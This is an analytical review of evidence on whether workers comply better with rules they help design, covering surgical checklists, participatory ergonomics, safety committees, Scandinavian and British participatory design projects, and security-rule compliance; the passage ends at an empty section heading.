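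From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they adopted a checklist. Adjusted for differences between patients, the rate of death within 30 days fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant.

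This null result is fairly informative because the study was large. The odds of death after the change were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.80 to 1.03. That interval is consistent with a reduction of up to a fifth, but not with a reduction of nearly half like the one in the eight hospitals.

The two studies do not clearly show that the checklist worked where local teams adapted it and failed where a government imposed it. Hospitals in Ontario could also use their own versions, and many trained their staff to use the checklist. Care there was probably better to begin with than in some of the eight hospitals in the earlier study, which included a district hospital in Tanzania, so the checklist had less room to improve it. The earlier study also had no comparison group of hospitals without a checklist, and hospital staff knew that observers were present, so it may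 have overstated the effect.

Two later studies had better comparisons. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced the checklist in surgical departments of two Norwegian hospitals in random order, using departments still waiting as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths fell too, but not by enough to rule out chance. The checklist can evidently help in a rich country, but the study randomised when each department got it, not whether staff had a say in it.

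*Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues, 2017) reports on a programme in South Carolina that helped hospitals to adapt a surgical checklist, try it out and win over their staff. In the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, the death rate within 30 days of an operation fell from 3.38 to 2.84 per cent between 2010 and 2013. In the other 44 hospitals, it went from 3.50 to 3.71 per cent. This fits the idea that a checklist does more good when staff have worked on it, but hospitals chose whether to join and whether to finish. Those able to complete a long programme were probably also good at other things that keep patients alive.

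### Ticking the list and doing the checks

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations. In an editorial published with the study, the surgeon and patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the most likely reason for the null result was that staff had often not really used it. Urbach and colleagues had no observers in operating rooms, so their data cannot show whether he was right. Researchers who watched operations elsewhere found some evidence for his explanation.

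Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, observed 142 operations at an American children's hospital. The hospital recorded the pre-incision part of the checklist as complete for every operation, but the observers never saw a team carry out all 13 checks. Teams carried out four on average. They almost always confirmed the patient's name and the procedure, but skipped most of the other checks.

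British operating theatres had a milder form of the same problem. Pickering, Robertson and colleagues (2013) watched 294 operations in five hospitals. Teams attempted the pause before the incision in 87 per cent of operations, but communicated everything on the list in only about 55 per cent of those attempts. The final check comes before the patient leaves, when the surgeon may already be writing up notes, and teams attempted it in 9 per cent of operations.

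A mandate that rewards hospitals for reporting completed checklists leads them to fill in the checklists, which would satisfy an auditor but does not in itself protect anyone. As with the call-scoring software, the logs can show excellent compliance even when the control has stopped working.

Staff skip some checks for practical reasons that they could have pointed out. Fourcade, Blache and colleagues (2012), in *Barriers to staff adoption of a surgical safety checklist*, studied 18 French cancer centres after France made the checklist compulsory. Staff used it in about 90 per cent of operations but completed it in only 61 per cent. The most common barrier, present in 16 of the centres, was that the checklist duplicated items on other lists staff already had to fill in, which may well lead them to tick boxes without repeating the checks.

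Russ, Sevdalis and colleagues (2015) interviewed 119 operating-theatre staff in ten English hospitals about the introduction of a checklist. Managers in some hospitals had planned the introduction in stages. In others, the checklist had just appeared, and staff felt it had been imposed on them. Staff said that it had helped to adapt the list to local needs, train people and show them local results. The barrier they mentioned most was resistance from colleagues, especially senior surgeons and anaesthetists.

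Conley, Singer and colleagues (2011), in *Effective Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation*, interviewed the people who introduced the checklist in five hospitals in Washington State. The checklist became established where leaders explained persuasively why it was needed and showed staff how to use it. Where leaders did neither, staff lost interest and eventually abandoned it, even though the hospital required it. This agrees with the experiments on goal setting, in which a good explanation of the goal produced much of the effect expected from letting people help set it.

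Both studies rely on interviews, and people who know that a checklist succeeded may remember its introduction more favorably. The interviews still make it likely that a careful introduction leads to more real checking. But the hospitals that did well combined involvement with explanation and training, so it is unclear how much of the extra checking is due to staff changing the list themselves.

### Does participation reduce pain and injury?

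In participatory ergonomics, workers help redesign their own work to prevent strain. A group typically works with an ergonomist to identify the tasks that cause pain, think of changes and make them. This differs from writing rules, but researchers have tested it in randomised trials, which provide the most rigorous evidence on whether workers' knowledge of a job prevents harm.

Haukka, Leino-Arjas and colleagues (2008) reported a trial with 504 workers in 119 municipal kitchens in four Finnish cities. They randomly assigned whole kitchens to the programme or to carry on as usual, so that workers in the programme would not share what they learned with a comparison group in the same kitchen. Over about a year, workers in the programme made 402 changes, such as altering equipment and how they organised tasks. However, when the researchers asked about pain in seven parts of the body every three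 months, they found no systematic difference between the groups during the programme or in the year after it.

Bias is unlikely to explain this result, because the workers knew which group they were in and reported their own pain, which should have favoured the programme. The programme didn't stall either, since the kitchens made hundreds of changes. Those changes may have been too small to matter, or the pain may have had causes outside the kitchen. A follow-up found that job satisfaction and stress had developed less favourably in the programme group than in the comparison group. The researchers linked this partly to reorganisations under way in two of the cities. Workers who had spent a year improving their kitchens would understandably be upset when someone above them reorganised the service.

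The Dutch Stay@Work trial, which Driessen, Proper and colleagues reported in 2011, covered 3,047 workers in 37 departments of four companies. In departments assigned to the programme, a working group chose the most important risks for back and neck pain and the best ways to reduce them. After a year, back pain and neck pain were no less common in these departments than in the others. Workers who already had back pain were somewhat more likely to recover from it, but this was one favourable result among several unfavourable ones.

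Stay@Work provides weaker evidence than the Finnish trial about whether workers' ideas are any good, because departments implemented only about a third of the measures that the groups had prioritized. It better illustrates a common weakness of participation, which is that a working group can quickly choose a new lifting aid but someone else has to find the money for it.

Evidence from before these trials was more favourable. A 2008 review by Rivilis, Van Eerd and colleagues found partial to moderate evidence that participatory ergonomics reduces pain, injuries and sick leave, but many of the studies they reviewed had no randomised comparison. The trials should lower expectations, though they do not prove that the approach never works. Neither trial measured whether workers followed safety rules more closely, so they did not test that route to preventing harm.

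### Safety committees and representatives

Serious injuries are too rare to study in most trials, so researchers have mainly compared injury rates in workplaces with and without safety committees or worker representatives. For years the leading British estimate came from Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995), who analysed a 1990 survey of private manufacturers. They compared seven kinds of joint arrangement with workplaces where managers alone dealt with safety.

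| Arrangement for safety | Estimated injuries per 1,000 employees |
|---|---|
| Managers alone | 10.6 |
| Committee, unions choose all worker members | 4.9 |
| Committee, unions choose some worker members | 7.2 |
| Committee, unions choose none | 5.7 |

The Health and Safety Commission, the HSE's governing body at the time, repeatedly cited this research. One of its documents said that workplaces with union safety representatives and joint committees had over 50 per cent fewer injuries. The figures should have prompted some doubt. If union involvement made the difference, the injury rate where unions chose some committee members should fall between the rates where they chose all and where they chose none, but the estimate is higher than both. The estimate for managers alone is also twice the average of 5.3 for manufacturing as a whole.

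Walters, Nichols and colleagues (2005), in *The role and effectiveness of safety representatives in influencing workplace health and safety*, tried to reproduce the analysis by Reilly's team with the same survey but could not. Reilly's team had found a statistically significant difference for only three of the seven arrangements. Two of these differences disappeared in the new analysis, and the third depended on 12 workplaces. The estimated rate where managers acted alone dropped from 10.6 to 5.1, which was close to the rates for joint arrangements.

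The cause was that the original analysis had too many variables for its number of workplaces. It included 42 variables, many of them for industries and regions, but only 432 workplaces, and one industry had only four. With so few workplaces per variable, assigning a few to a different category can change the result completely, and Walters and colleagues had to guess some of the original assignments. Their own estimate of what committees do is therefore no more reliable, but their analysis shows that the question cannot be answered from this survey. They deserve credit for saying so in a report for the HSE, whose own documents had relied on the earlier figures.

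Walters and colleagues still conclude from the wider literature that joint arrangements probably lead to better results than management acting alone. Several American studies found no connection between injuries and simply having a committee, but did find one where a union was involved or the members had training. In public-sector workplaces in New Jersey, committees with more worker involvement reported fewer injuries and illnesses. An Irish study of construction sites looked at compliance and found that the presence of a safety representative had the strongest relationship with it of any factor, while the general quality of safety management had no influence.

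Workplaces with representatives may differ from others to begin with, and representatives also affect how many injuries people report. In *Coal Mine Safety* (2013), a study of American underground coal mines, Alison Morantz found that unionised mines had 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 per cent fewer deaths, but more injuries in total. The most likely explanation is that union miners reported minor injuries that others did not. Deaths and serious injuries are harder to hide, so those figures are more reliable than the total.

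Her study concerns unions as a whole, which also bargain over pay and can call strikes, and the wide range for deaths shows how uncertain the size of the effect is. Sojourner and Yang (2022) came closer to a fair experiment by comparing American workplaces where a union narrowly won a vote with those where it narrowly lost. Luck largely decides such close votes, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. After a win, government safety inspectors visited more often, worker representatives accompanied them more often, and the inspectors found more violations. This was probably because someone was now showing the inspectors where to look, rather than because the unionised workplaces had become less compliant.

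This suggests that representation can improve compliance for reasons that have little to do with workers' attitudes. Many safety rules apply to the employer, who must guard machines and provide equipment, and a representative can hold managers to these rules. According to Walters and colleagues, the conditions for effective representation include strong laws, outside inspection, committed senior managers and trade union backing. Most of the ten British workplaces they studied in depth, in chemicals and construction, did not meet these conditions.

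### Would workers write laxer rules?

Safety professionals have a reasonable worry about letting workers help to write safety rules. Workers on piece rates gain from speed, and anyone may prefer a comfortable rule to a safe one. Experience is also a poor guide to some dangers. Iszatt-White (2007), in *Catching them at it*, studied road maintenance crews in Britain and drew attention to risks whose known consequences people underestimate. A worker who has never seen anyone suddenly go deaf on the job may think ear defenders a nuisance. He knows a great deal about how the job is done, but he cannot learn from his own experience what the noise will do to his hearing in 20 years.

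Workers may also weaken a rule that protects other people. Solsky, Berry and colleagues (2020) compared modified surgical checklists from many countries and found that hospitals often dropped items meant to get the team to talk to each other. Those items made the checklist useful, but they can feel awkward, particularly to a senior surgeon, and a patient under anaesthetic cannot object when they are left out.

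Defenders of participation reply that workers already make their own laxer rules whenever the official ones are unworkable. In a survey of Dutch railway workers by Rien Elling (1991), 95 per cent said they could never finish the work on time if they kept to the rules. Almost half never looked at the rule book. A strict rule that people ignore protects them less than a moderate one they follow, and newcomers who see it ignored learn not to take rules seriously. The workers had some interest in calling the rules impossible, since that excuses breaking them, but excuses alone are unlikely to explain such a high proportion. Work-to-rule campaigns, in which staff put pressure on an employer by doing exactly what the rule book requires, would be pointless if staff normally worked that way.

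The argument for relaxing a safety rule is persuasive when most people already break it. It is much weaker when most people follow the rule, because relaxing it reduces protection and gains little compliance. An unworkable rule can also sometimes be made workable without relaxing it. If forklift drivers speed because they have too little time to unload, the warehouse could allow more time and keep the speed limit. If workers have a say in the wording of the rule but not in the schedule, they have little choice but to ask for a laxer rule.

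There is not much evidence on whether workers usually want stricter or looser rules. Safety representatives often press for stricter precautions than managers want, which is why Norwegian law lets them halt dangerous work. The Norwegian supply crews got simpler procedures, but a short procedure can be as strict as a long one. Groups within a company may also want different things. Lofquist, Dyson and Trønnes studied how rules differ from practice in a Norwegian oil and gas organisation by comparing its sub-cultures, including managers and engineers, because office staff may see a departure from the rules as misconduct when deck crews consider it ordinary skill.

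Employers can reduce the risk of lax rules by dividing the work according to who knows what. An occupational hygienist can measure the noise and determine what level damages hearing, while the road crew can say which ear defenders let them hear a reversing lorry. The crew can then look for a pair that meets the limit and that people will wear, without having to decide how much hearing loss is acceptable.

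## What did participatory design of computer systems find?

Workers can ignore a bad safety rule on paper more easily than one built into their software. From the early 1970s, researchers in Scandinavia and Britain tried to involve workers before such rules were built in. Their approach became known as participatory design, in which the future users of a system help to design it.

Workers in these projects produced good designs, and Norwegian unions won lasting rights to information about new systems. At a Swedish repair shop, a union halted a system that would have prescribed every movement of a job. But enthusiastic users could abandon a system they had helped to design. Later reviews found modest benefits on average, larger for attitudes than for productivity. Most of this research concerns tools that people might want to use, so it is weak evidence about controls they would rather not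 have.

### Two reasons to take part, and two tests of success

*User Participation* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994) repeats three reasons for participation that two Scandinavian researchers gave in 1977. Participation improves the knowledge that goes into a system. It also gives people realistic expectations and reduces their resistance. Finally, it makes the workplace more democratic, because people have a right to take part in decisions likely to affect their work.

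The argument from knowledge and the argument from rights lead to different tests of success. If users take part because of what they know, the system should work better than one that experts designed alone, and people should keep using it. If they take part because they have a right to, participation should give them influence, including over later decisions. Workers might use that influence to reject the system, so a project could fail the knowledge test and still pass the rights test.

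Workers' knowledge can improve a system without giving them any say in what it is for. For example, call-centre agents who explain how they calm a bereaved caller may help to build excellent software that then takes over their calls.

### The Norwegian metalworkers

In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union, the largest union in Norway, decided to start its own research on computers and planning. Kristen Nygaard and Terje Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, call it the first major research project in Norway that a union conducted without employers. Nygaard, a computer scientist, had become concerned about the social effects of computerisation.

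The project began in 1971 with a conventional plan. Two researchers and two union officials would study computer systems, survey the union's goals and write demands, while local unions at four workplaces commented. Ehn reports in *Scandinavian Design* that the union people could not apply the findings to their daily work. The union had no settled goals that research could serve, whereas managers had discussed for decades what they wanted from planning systems.

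Local unions then took over choosing the problems, and the researchers helped them. Groups of union members at each workplace met at least twice a week for two or three hours. They started with problems every worker knew and looked for technical knowledge as they needed it. One group evaluated a production information system that the company was still developing, and another proposed a new way to organise an assembly line.

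The most tangible result was a series of "data agreements". The first was a local agreement in early 1974, and the national federations of unions and employers signed a central agreement in April 1975. The central agreement required managers to inform shop stewards about computer systems in language that non-specialists could understand, early enough for the stewards to comment before managers carried out their decisions. Stewards also gained access to all documentation on the hardware and software covered by the agreement. Many workplaces elected "data shop stewards" to use these rights.

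This was consultation, since managers still decided, but the rights outlasted the project. The University of Oslo's *Participatory Design* (2022), a set of lecture slides, traces today's legal duty to involve employees, set out in the Norwegian Working Environment Act, to Nygaard's work with the unions. Bjerknes and Bratteteig give more of the credit for the 1977 Act to an earlier programme that unions and employers ran together. On either account, the union had considerable influence. Neither account measures whether workers were more willing to follow the systems that managers introduced after consulting them.

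### A union halts a work-measurement system

The Swedish project DEMOS, which began in 1975, is more relevant to controls because one of its four workplaces was about to get a system that its workers did not want. In 1974 the State Railways told the union at its locomotive repair shop in Örebro that it would introduce a planning system called ISA-KLAR. The union had recently got rid of piecework there. According to Ehn, who took part in DEMOS, management's project groups interviewed repair workers about their jobs, divided each job into small steps and combined the results with standard data on work movements from several large companies. The computer could then issue instructions on which tools to fetch, when to crawl into position and when to remove a particular pin.

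Every project group had at least one union representative, so workers were formally participating. After two years, the union was dissatisfied with how little information and influence this gave it. In March 1976 it set up its own investigation with 14 participants and asked the DEMOS researchers to check the system's timings. In discussion, they agreed that the timings mattered much less than the prospect of unskilled work, and the investigation turned to the more basic question of how the shop should plan its work.

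Management's groups had never put that question on their agenda, and the consultants went on developing ISA-KLAR there under cover of technical discussion. The union concluded that the system had to stop until an agreement regulated its design and use. Its national organisation backed this position, and management officially accepted it. New planning groups, each with two repair workers, a supervisor and a production technician, then proposed that workers learn every task from dismantling to final installation and that teams plan their own work.

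The union succeeded without a legal veto. A Swedish law that took effect in January 1977 obliged employers to negotiate before major changes, but they could still decide alone if the talks failed. Unlike the representatives in management's groups, the Örebro workers had their own analysis and the backing of a national union.

Ehn quotes a 1988 report that credits a later agreement on computer systems with opening a real dialogue with management. The report adds that the shop got a new director whose ideas largely overlapped with the union's. This is some evidence of lasting influence, though the new director could have brought about much of the change himself. The repair workers also said they had shown that the shop could run well without ISA-KLAR. They may have been right, but nobody ran the two arrangements side by side.

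### Graphic workers design a tool

DEMOS and similar projects frustrated researchers because unions could influence how a firm introduced a system but had to choose among systems that vendors had designed for managers. In UTOPIA, which began in 1981, the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and researchers in Sweden and Denmark tried to design better software for laying out newspaper pages and processing images. Lundin (2011) reports in *Designing Democracy* that most of the money came from two Swedish public bodies, and doubts that the project could have happened without such support.

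The researchers first tried to describe the work in data-flow diagrams, but the graphic workers understood little of them. The team made progress when it visited other workplaces and built mock-ups. Bødker, Ehn and colleagues list several in *Co-operative Design*, including a wooden mouse, a cardboard laser printer and sequences of slides that stood in for a screen. With these, a graphic worker could lay out a page and show what she needed without first putting her skill into words.

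Liber, a state-owned publisher and computer supplier, based its TIPS system largely on the team's specification. The Stockholm newspaper Aftonbladet used a pilot version of the image system in production. Liber then ran short of capital and sold the rights before finishing a commercial product. The failure therefore shows little about whether the workers had designed a good tool, and the pilot was too small to answer that question.

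According to Lundin, the team published the specification's requirements in 1983, and unions also used them in bargaining as a guide to what to demand of new technology. An observer noted in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupation to a much greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. UTOPIA may have helped, but Swedish unions were also much stronger, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect.

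Looking back in 2000, Bødker and colleagues, four participants in UTOPIA, recalled that during the project's period managers opposed the changes to work that unions wanted, unions opposed the managers' technology, and production did not change. The unions learned a good deal about technology and contributed to new laws and agreements, but work did not really become more rewarding. In the participants' view, the lasting results were the design methods and what graphic workers had learned to ask for.

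UTOPIA also raises a problem for the argument from rights. The project represented graphic workers, but newspapers also employed women who typed up journalists' copy, and a new system could shift tasks between these groups. Bjerknes and Bratteteig find it hard to see that the typists' interests affected the agreements the project approved. They conclude that UTOPIA supported skilled men at the expense of women and unskilled men. Ehn acknowledges the rivalry between occupations and warns that if unions fail to cooperate, this could do more to defeat the project's aims than employers or vendors could.

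### ETHICS in British offices

In Britain, Enid Mumford started from the idea that a firm should design its technology and its jobs together. She called her method ETHICS (Effective Technical and Human Implementation of Computer-based Systems). Her *Designing for Freedom in a Technical World* draws on the American administrator Mary Parker Follett, who argued in the 1920s and 1930s that firms would be more efficient if employees helped solve problems and make decisions. This view combines the two arguments for participation and assumes they rarely conflict.

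The method grew out of a mistake at Turners Asbestos Cement. Mumford surveyed the sales office clerks about their jobs and suggested that they think about solutions to the problems they raised. She then forgot her suggestion and passed the survey results to the technical designers. When the designers presented their plan, the clerks listened in silence, and then one of them politely presented the clerks' own plan. Porra and Hirschheim (2007), in *A Lifetime of Theory and Action on the Ethical Use of Computers*, report that the firm adopted the clerks' plan, which solved most of the office's efficiency and job satisfaction problems.

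At Rolls-Royce Aerospace, Mumford made this kind of involvement deliberate. The firm wanted to computerise a department that paid suppliers' invoices, where morale was low and young people refused to work. The project went through these steps:

1. Each section of the department sent a representative to a design group, which also included the systems analyst. A senior clerk chaired it and Mumford acted as facilitator.
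2. The manager discussed the department's problems with clerks in small groups, and a steering committee approved the objectives that emerged.
3. The analyst designed a technical system to meet the objectives, while the design group worked out three ways of organising the work.
4. All the clerks discussed the options at a meeting chaired by a union official, and the department chose teams that would each handle everything for a set of suppliers.

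Some clerks thought the new jobs too demanding and asked to stay on routine work, so the firm created a service centre for them. Workers who share in a decision do not all want the same thing, and in this case a compromise was easy to arrange. Porra and Hirschheim say the department became motivated and knowledgeable, and that other departments took an interest in its staff. They rely largely on Mumford's own publications, and they do not compare the department with one that got new software and better jobs without a design group.

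The American computer maker Digital provides the best evidence against expecting too much of participation. Its sales staff often made mistakes when listing the parts of a customer's machine, which cost the company millions of dollars a year. Digital built a program called XSEL to check the lists. Salespeople served in the design group, specified what they needed and tested successive versions. The company kept other sales offices informed by email and consulted them when the group could not settle an argument.

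When XSEL was ready, the offices were enthusiastic, but they gradually stopped using it and errors increased again. XSEL added a step to each sale, and a salesperson could make a rough list in her head faster than the program could work through its 15,000 rules. The company also lost more from her mistakes than she did. A survey taken only at the launch would have found high acceptance and made the project look like a success.

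XSEL also shows the limits of users' knowledge. Salespeople knew what information they needed, but they could hardly have known how slow a mature version would be or how they would feel about the extra step a year later. Hawgood, Land and Mumford say in *A Participative Approach to Forward Planning and System Change* that participation can improve design if users get the necessary skills.

Scandinavian researchers criticised this British tradition for assuming that workers and managers want the same things. Ehn points out that employers controlled most of the experiments it inspired in Sweden, and confined the changes to the shop floor. Bjerknes and Bratteteig, however, find the two traditions hard to tell apart in practice, because every project inside an organisation needed some cooperation from management. The traditions differ more clearly in whether workers had independent advice. The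 Örebro union had its own investigation, while the Rolls-Royce clerks relied on a facilitator who worked with the firm.

### What the reviews of many projects found

Individual projects are poor evidence of the usual effect of user participation, especially when the people who ran the projects also wrote the histories of them. Researchers in information systems have therefore measured participation across many projects and correlated it with each system's success.

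*Does User Participation Lead to System Success?* (Harris and Weistroffer, 2008) cites two reviews in which only 36 and 37 per cent of early studies found a positive link between user participation and system success. But counting studies this way can hide a real effect. If the true correlation were 0.2 and every study had 60 participants, only about a third of the studies would find a statistically significant link. A meta-analysis avoids this problem by averaging effect sizes.

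| Review | Studies | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Hwang and Thorn (1999), in *The effect of user engagement on system success* | 25 | Moderate correlation with system quality, use and satisfaction; minimal with effects on individuals' work |
| He and King (2008), in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* | 82 | Minimal to moderate benefit, larger for attitudes and behaviour than for productivity |
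| Abelein and Paech (2013), in *Understanding the Influence of User Participation and Involvement on System Success* | 22 surveys and earlier reviews | Mostly positive correlations with success |

He and King compared their results with Miller and Monge's meta-analysis of participation in management generally. The effects on attitudes were similar, but He and King found smaller effects on productivity, even though Miller and Monge's average correlation for productivity at work was already low, at 0.15.

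The later review by Abelein and Paech does not overturn this. A majority of positive correlations makes it likelier that the effect exists, but does not show that it is large, since the correlations could all be tiny. *A Critical Review of the Role of User Participation in IS Success*, which covers 46 studies, also concludes that the exact relationship between participation and results remains unclear. Firms also choose which projects to open to users, and may choose the ones that look easiest or those already in trouble.

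He and King advise firms to choose the form of participation according to what they want from it. A firm that wants acceptance should aim to make users feel psychologically involved, while one that wants productivity should get users' knowledge of the work to the developers. This is sensible advice for a project manager, but it also allows the pseudo participation that Pateman criticised.

### Why these averages do not cover unwanted controls

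Abelein and Paech looked for these measures of success: satisfaction, ease of use, system use, system quality, data quality, and finishing on time and within budget. These suit a tool such as XSEL, which people can ignore if it doesn't help them, but not the call-scoring software, which an agent cannot refuse and might object to because its data quality is high.

Abelein and Paech define involvement as how important and personally relevant a system is to a user. An agent whose bonus depends on her score would rate the software as highly important and relevant but might strongly oppose it, so high involvement here does not necessarily mean support.

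A review that measures success by whether a system met its objectives takes those objectives as given. By that measure, ISA-KLAR would count as a failure, although the repair workers thought halting it was the best result of their participation. None of the success measures on the list shows whether people follow a control or find ways around it. Applying the averages to monitoring or access limits means assuming that people respond to a restriction as they do to a tool, and even with a tool, goodwill can fade, as it did with XSEL.

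### Letting people vote on an algorithm

A graphic worker could show designers how she laid out a page, but it is harder for people to show how they would balance fairness against speed across thousands of decisions. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee and colleagues (2019) addressed this by building a model of each participant's judgement and counting each model's output as a vote. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organisations that feed people. Someone has to decide which organisation gets each donation, and the nearest one may not have the greatest need.

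The participants were donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the non-profit's employees. The method worked like this:

1. The researchers asked them which facts should count, such as travel distance, local poverty and how recently an organisation had received food.
2. Each participant chose between pairs of possible recipients, from which software inferred how much weight she gave each fact. She could also write her own scoring rule.
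3. She compared the resulting models and picked the one that represented her best.
4. For each donation, every model ranked the possible recipients and gave them points by rank. With three recipients, the first would get two points, the second one and the last none. The totals, weighted by stakeholder group, produced a recommendation.
5. An employee saw the leading candidates, with an explanation, and made the final choice.

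Participants felt confident that the models represented them and thought the process was fairer. The algorithm also distributed food more equitably than the employees had. Building it exposed inconsistencies in the employees' own decisions, a benefit that a discussion of general principles might have missed.

These participants decided much more than how a screen looked. But they were allocating food to others, so they had less reason to resist the result than workers whose own pay is at stake. Call-centre agents could use the same method to decide how their scores should weigh accuracy against sympathy, but not to decide that scores must never affect pay, unless someone offered them that choice.

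The agreement on algorithmic management that Milanez's German participants reached in a 2025 simulation is closer to ordinary employment, and it gives some support to the argument from knowledge. But a simulation cannot show whether people would keep using a design they once liked, and XSEL's users did not.

### Do AI projects consult people without giving them power?

Critics say that many AI projects invite people to take part but keep the important decisions from them. The review by Delgado and colleagues gives this criticism considerable support, since participants in the projects it covered could rarely comment on the model and could never reject AI. Workers' representatives in management's groups at Örebro in 1975 were similarly limited. They could discuss the details of ISA-KLAR but not whether the shop needed it.

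The criticism is weaker if it implies that influence over details is worthless. The Rolls-Royce clerks had no recorded right to refuse computers, but they helped choose how their department would work. A reviewer who codes what participants could decide therefore also needs to know how much each decision mattered to them.

Giving participants control of a design also does not guarantee any change at work. Bjerknes and Bratteteig argue that if an organisation is unwilling to carry out a group's proposals, the project remains a nice experiment for those who took part. Bødker and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in a later project at the Danish labour inspectorate, where a friendly atmosphere led even researchers who cared about power to overlook it until a real conflict arose. They also had trouble getting participants released from their normal work.

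By May 1978, such problems had led the Örebro union to make demands that included negotiating a project's aims before it started, approving the design methods and giving participants whatever training the union thought they needed. The union also wanted resources for its own parallel investigation, with the employer counting the cost as part of the investment in the new system.

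## Do staff keep to security and containment rules they helped to set?

Security rules usually slow people down, unlike software for laying out newspaper pages, which helps them do their jobs. Employees may need permission to open a file, or have to check who sent an email before answering it. Security rules therefore resemble the unwanted controls that most participatory design research left out.

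Group discussions about security seem to make employees more alert. In one experiment, employees who took part in them reported suspicious emails more often weeks later. Auditors and security specialists also see fewer faulty controls in companies where users help to manage risks. But neither finding shows that people follow a restriction more closely because they helped to set it. In surveys of AI at work, many employees, including senior ones, report using tools their employer has not approved.

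### Why staff work around security rules

People can neglect security rules without objecting to security. The users Albrechtsen (2006) interviewed said they were motivated to protect information, but they did little in practice. A heavy load of security tasks conflicted with their work, and written requirements and general awareness campaigns had little effect by themselves.

Suppose the call centre requires a supervisor's approval for every refund. An agent who handles 12 refunds a shift and waits three minutes for each approval loses 36 minutes, but the firm still judges her by the number of calls she takes. Getting round the rule saves her time, and the firm and its customers bear most of the loss if something goes wrong.

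She may also be unaware of the risk, because most shortcuts have no visible consequence and someone whose mistake lets an attacker in may never find out. The security team knows more about attacks but less about her job. Albrechtsen and Hovden (2009) found that security professionals mainly saw users as a threat, while users saw themselves as an untapped resource. The two groups had little contact, so security managers tended to base their methods on unrealistic assumptions about users' working day.

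Other rules make it hard for staff to do their work, sometimes only for certain people. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom used generative AI even though their employers had banned it. One described a choice between using it secretly and working more slowly. Without it, reading a chat message in a meeting could mean pressing a series of buttons while everyone waited. If these employees had helped to write the ban, they could have asked for an exception before they needed one. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, 2016) treats non-compliance in large organisations as something managers can use to improve security.

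As with safety rules, employees can point out which requirements are unworkable, and the security team can explain risks that employees do not see. But the agent will still have a reason to skip approvals if the firm listens to her and then keeps both the three-minute wait and the call target.

### What auditors say about user participation

The best-known study of users' role in security, Spears and Barki's *User Participation in Information Systems Security Risk Management* (2010), examined how organisations complied with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. This American law requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, such as rules on who can change an account and who must approve a payment.

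Spears and Barki interviewed 11 informants in five organisations about what users did and what the results were. They built a model from the answers and earlier theories of user participation, then tested it in a survey of 228 members of ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and governance. In the model, participation makes users more aware of security, aligns security with business needs and leads to better-designed controls, all of which improve how the controls perform.

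Survey respondents reported whether business managers and staff did tasks such as defining access rules or testing controls. They rated users' awareness by whether people who handled financial information knew the policies or often needed reminding. They rated control performance by whether deficiencies had become fewer or less serious over the past year, and whether the controls had become more efficient. The table gives the correlations between these answers.

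| How users took part | Awareness | Sense of ownership | Fewer deficiencies | More efficient controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing risks | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Defining, reviewing or approving controls | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Taking on formal responsibility | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

Awareness explains only part of the connection between participation and performance. Users' participation in managing risks had a correlation of 0.32 with awareness, which had a correlation of 0.36 with fewer deficiencies. If participation reduced deficiencies only by raising awareness, its correlation with fewer deficiencies would be about 0.32 × 0.36, or 0.12, but it was 0.30. Better design may account for some of the rest, because users know how the business works and can tell when a control does not fit.

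The respondents were mostly the kind of people who check or run controls, not the users, and they described how others in their company behaved. This has an advantage, since employees may hide their own lapses. But a specialist who gets on well with the business side may rate it highly for both participation and awareness, which would inflate the correlation, as in surveys of workers. Some respondents were probably also rating improvements they had been responsible for.

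The measures also do not capture compliance directly. A control that gives access to the wrong people is deficient even if everyone follows it exactly. Some items under formal responsibility, such as senior managers reviewing the security policy, did not require users to take part. Defining, reviewing or approving controls is the closest to helping to set a rule. It had the lowest correlations with awareness and with fewer deficiencies, though differences this small could be due to chance.

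All the companies were under pressure from the same law. Those that took it most seriously probably involved more people and also repaired more controls, which would produce these correlations even if involving people made no difference.

Kalelo-Phiri (2012), in *Understanding the effects of user participation in Information Security Risk Management*, asked the same question in South Africa and Malawi and also concluded that participation helps. The questionnaires again went to security administrators and auditors, so the statistical findings have the same weakness as the American ones. Kalelo-Phiri also interviewed users at a water utility in Malawi.

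### Discussing security in small groups

An intervention offers a stronger test than a survey. *Improving information security awareness and behaviour through dialogue, participation and collective reflection* (Albrechtsen and Hovden, 2010) reports one in which employees discussed security in small workshops. The researchers surveyed participants and a comparison group once before the workshops and twice afterwards. Participants improved on a broad range of indicators of awareness and behaviour, while the comparison group changed little.

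Because the study had a comparison group, a company-wide campaign or a well-publicised attack is unlikely to have caused the improvement. But the study measured behaviour with questionnaires, and people who have just discussed good security habits with their colleagues know which answers to give. The researchers describe the changes as short-term.

The workshops also gave employees a chance to discuss security, though not a vote on the rules. They combined voice with information about the reasons, and either could have caused the improvement. Information can evidently have some effect without much discussion. *Effects on employees' information security abilities by e-learning* reports that an e-learning tool improved knowledge, awareness and behaviour in the short term, in a study of 1,897 employees that also had a comparison group. The two programmes were not tested in the same trial, so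 it is unclear which works better.

In his doctoral thesis, *Friend or foe?* (2008), Albrechtsen judges participation the most effective way to improve individual security performance and says that organisations make only modest use of it. His intervention supports the view that participation can help, but showing that it is the most effective way would require direct comparisons with the alternatives.

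### Did people behave differently afterwards?

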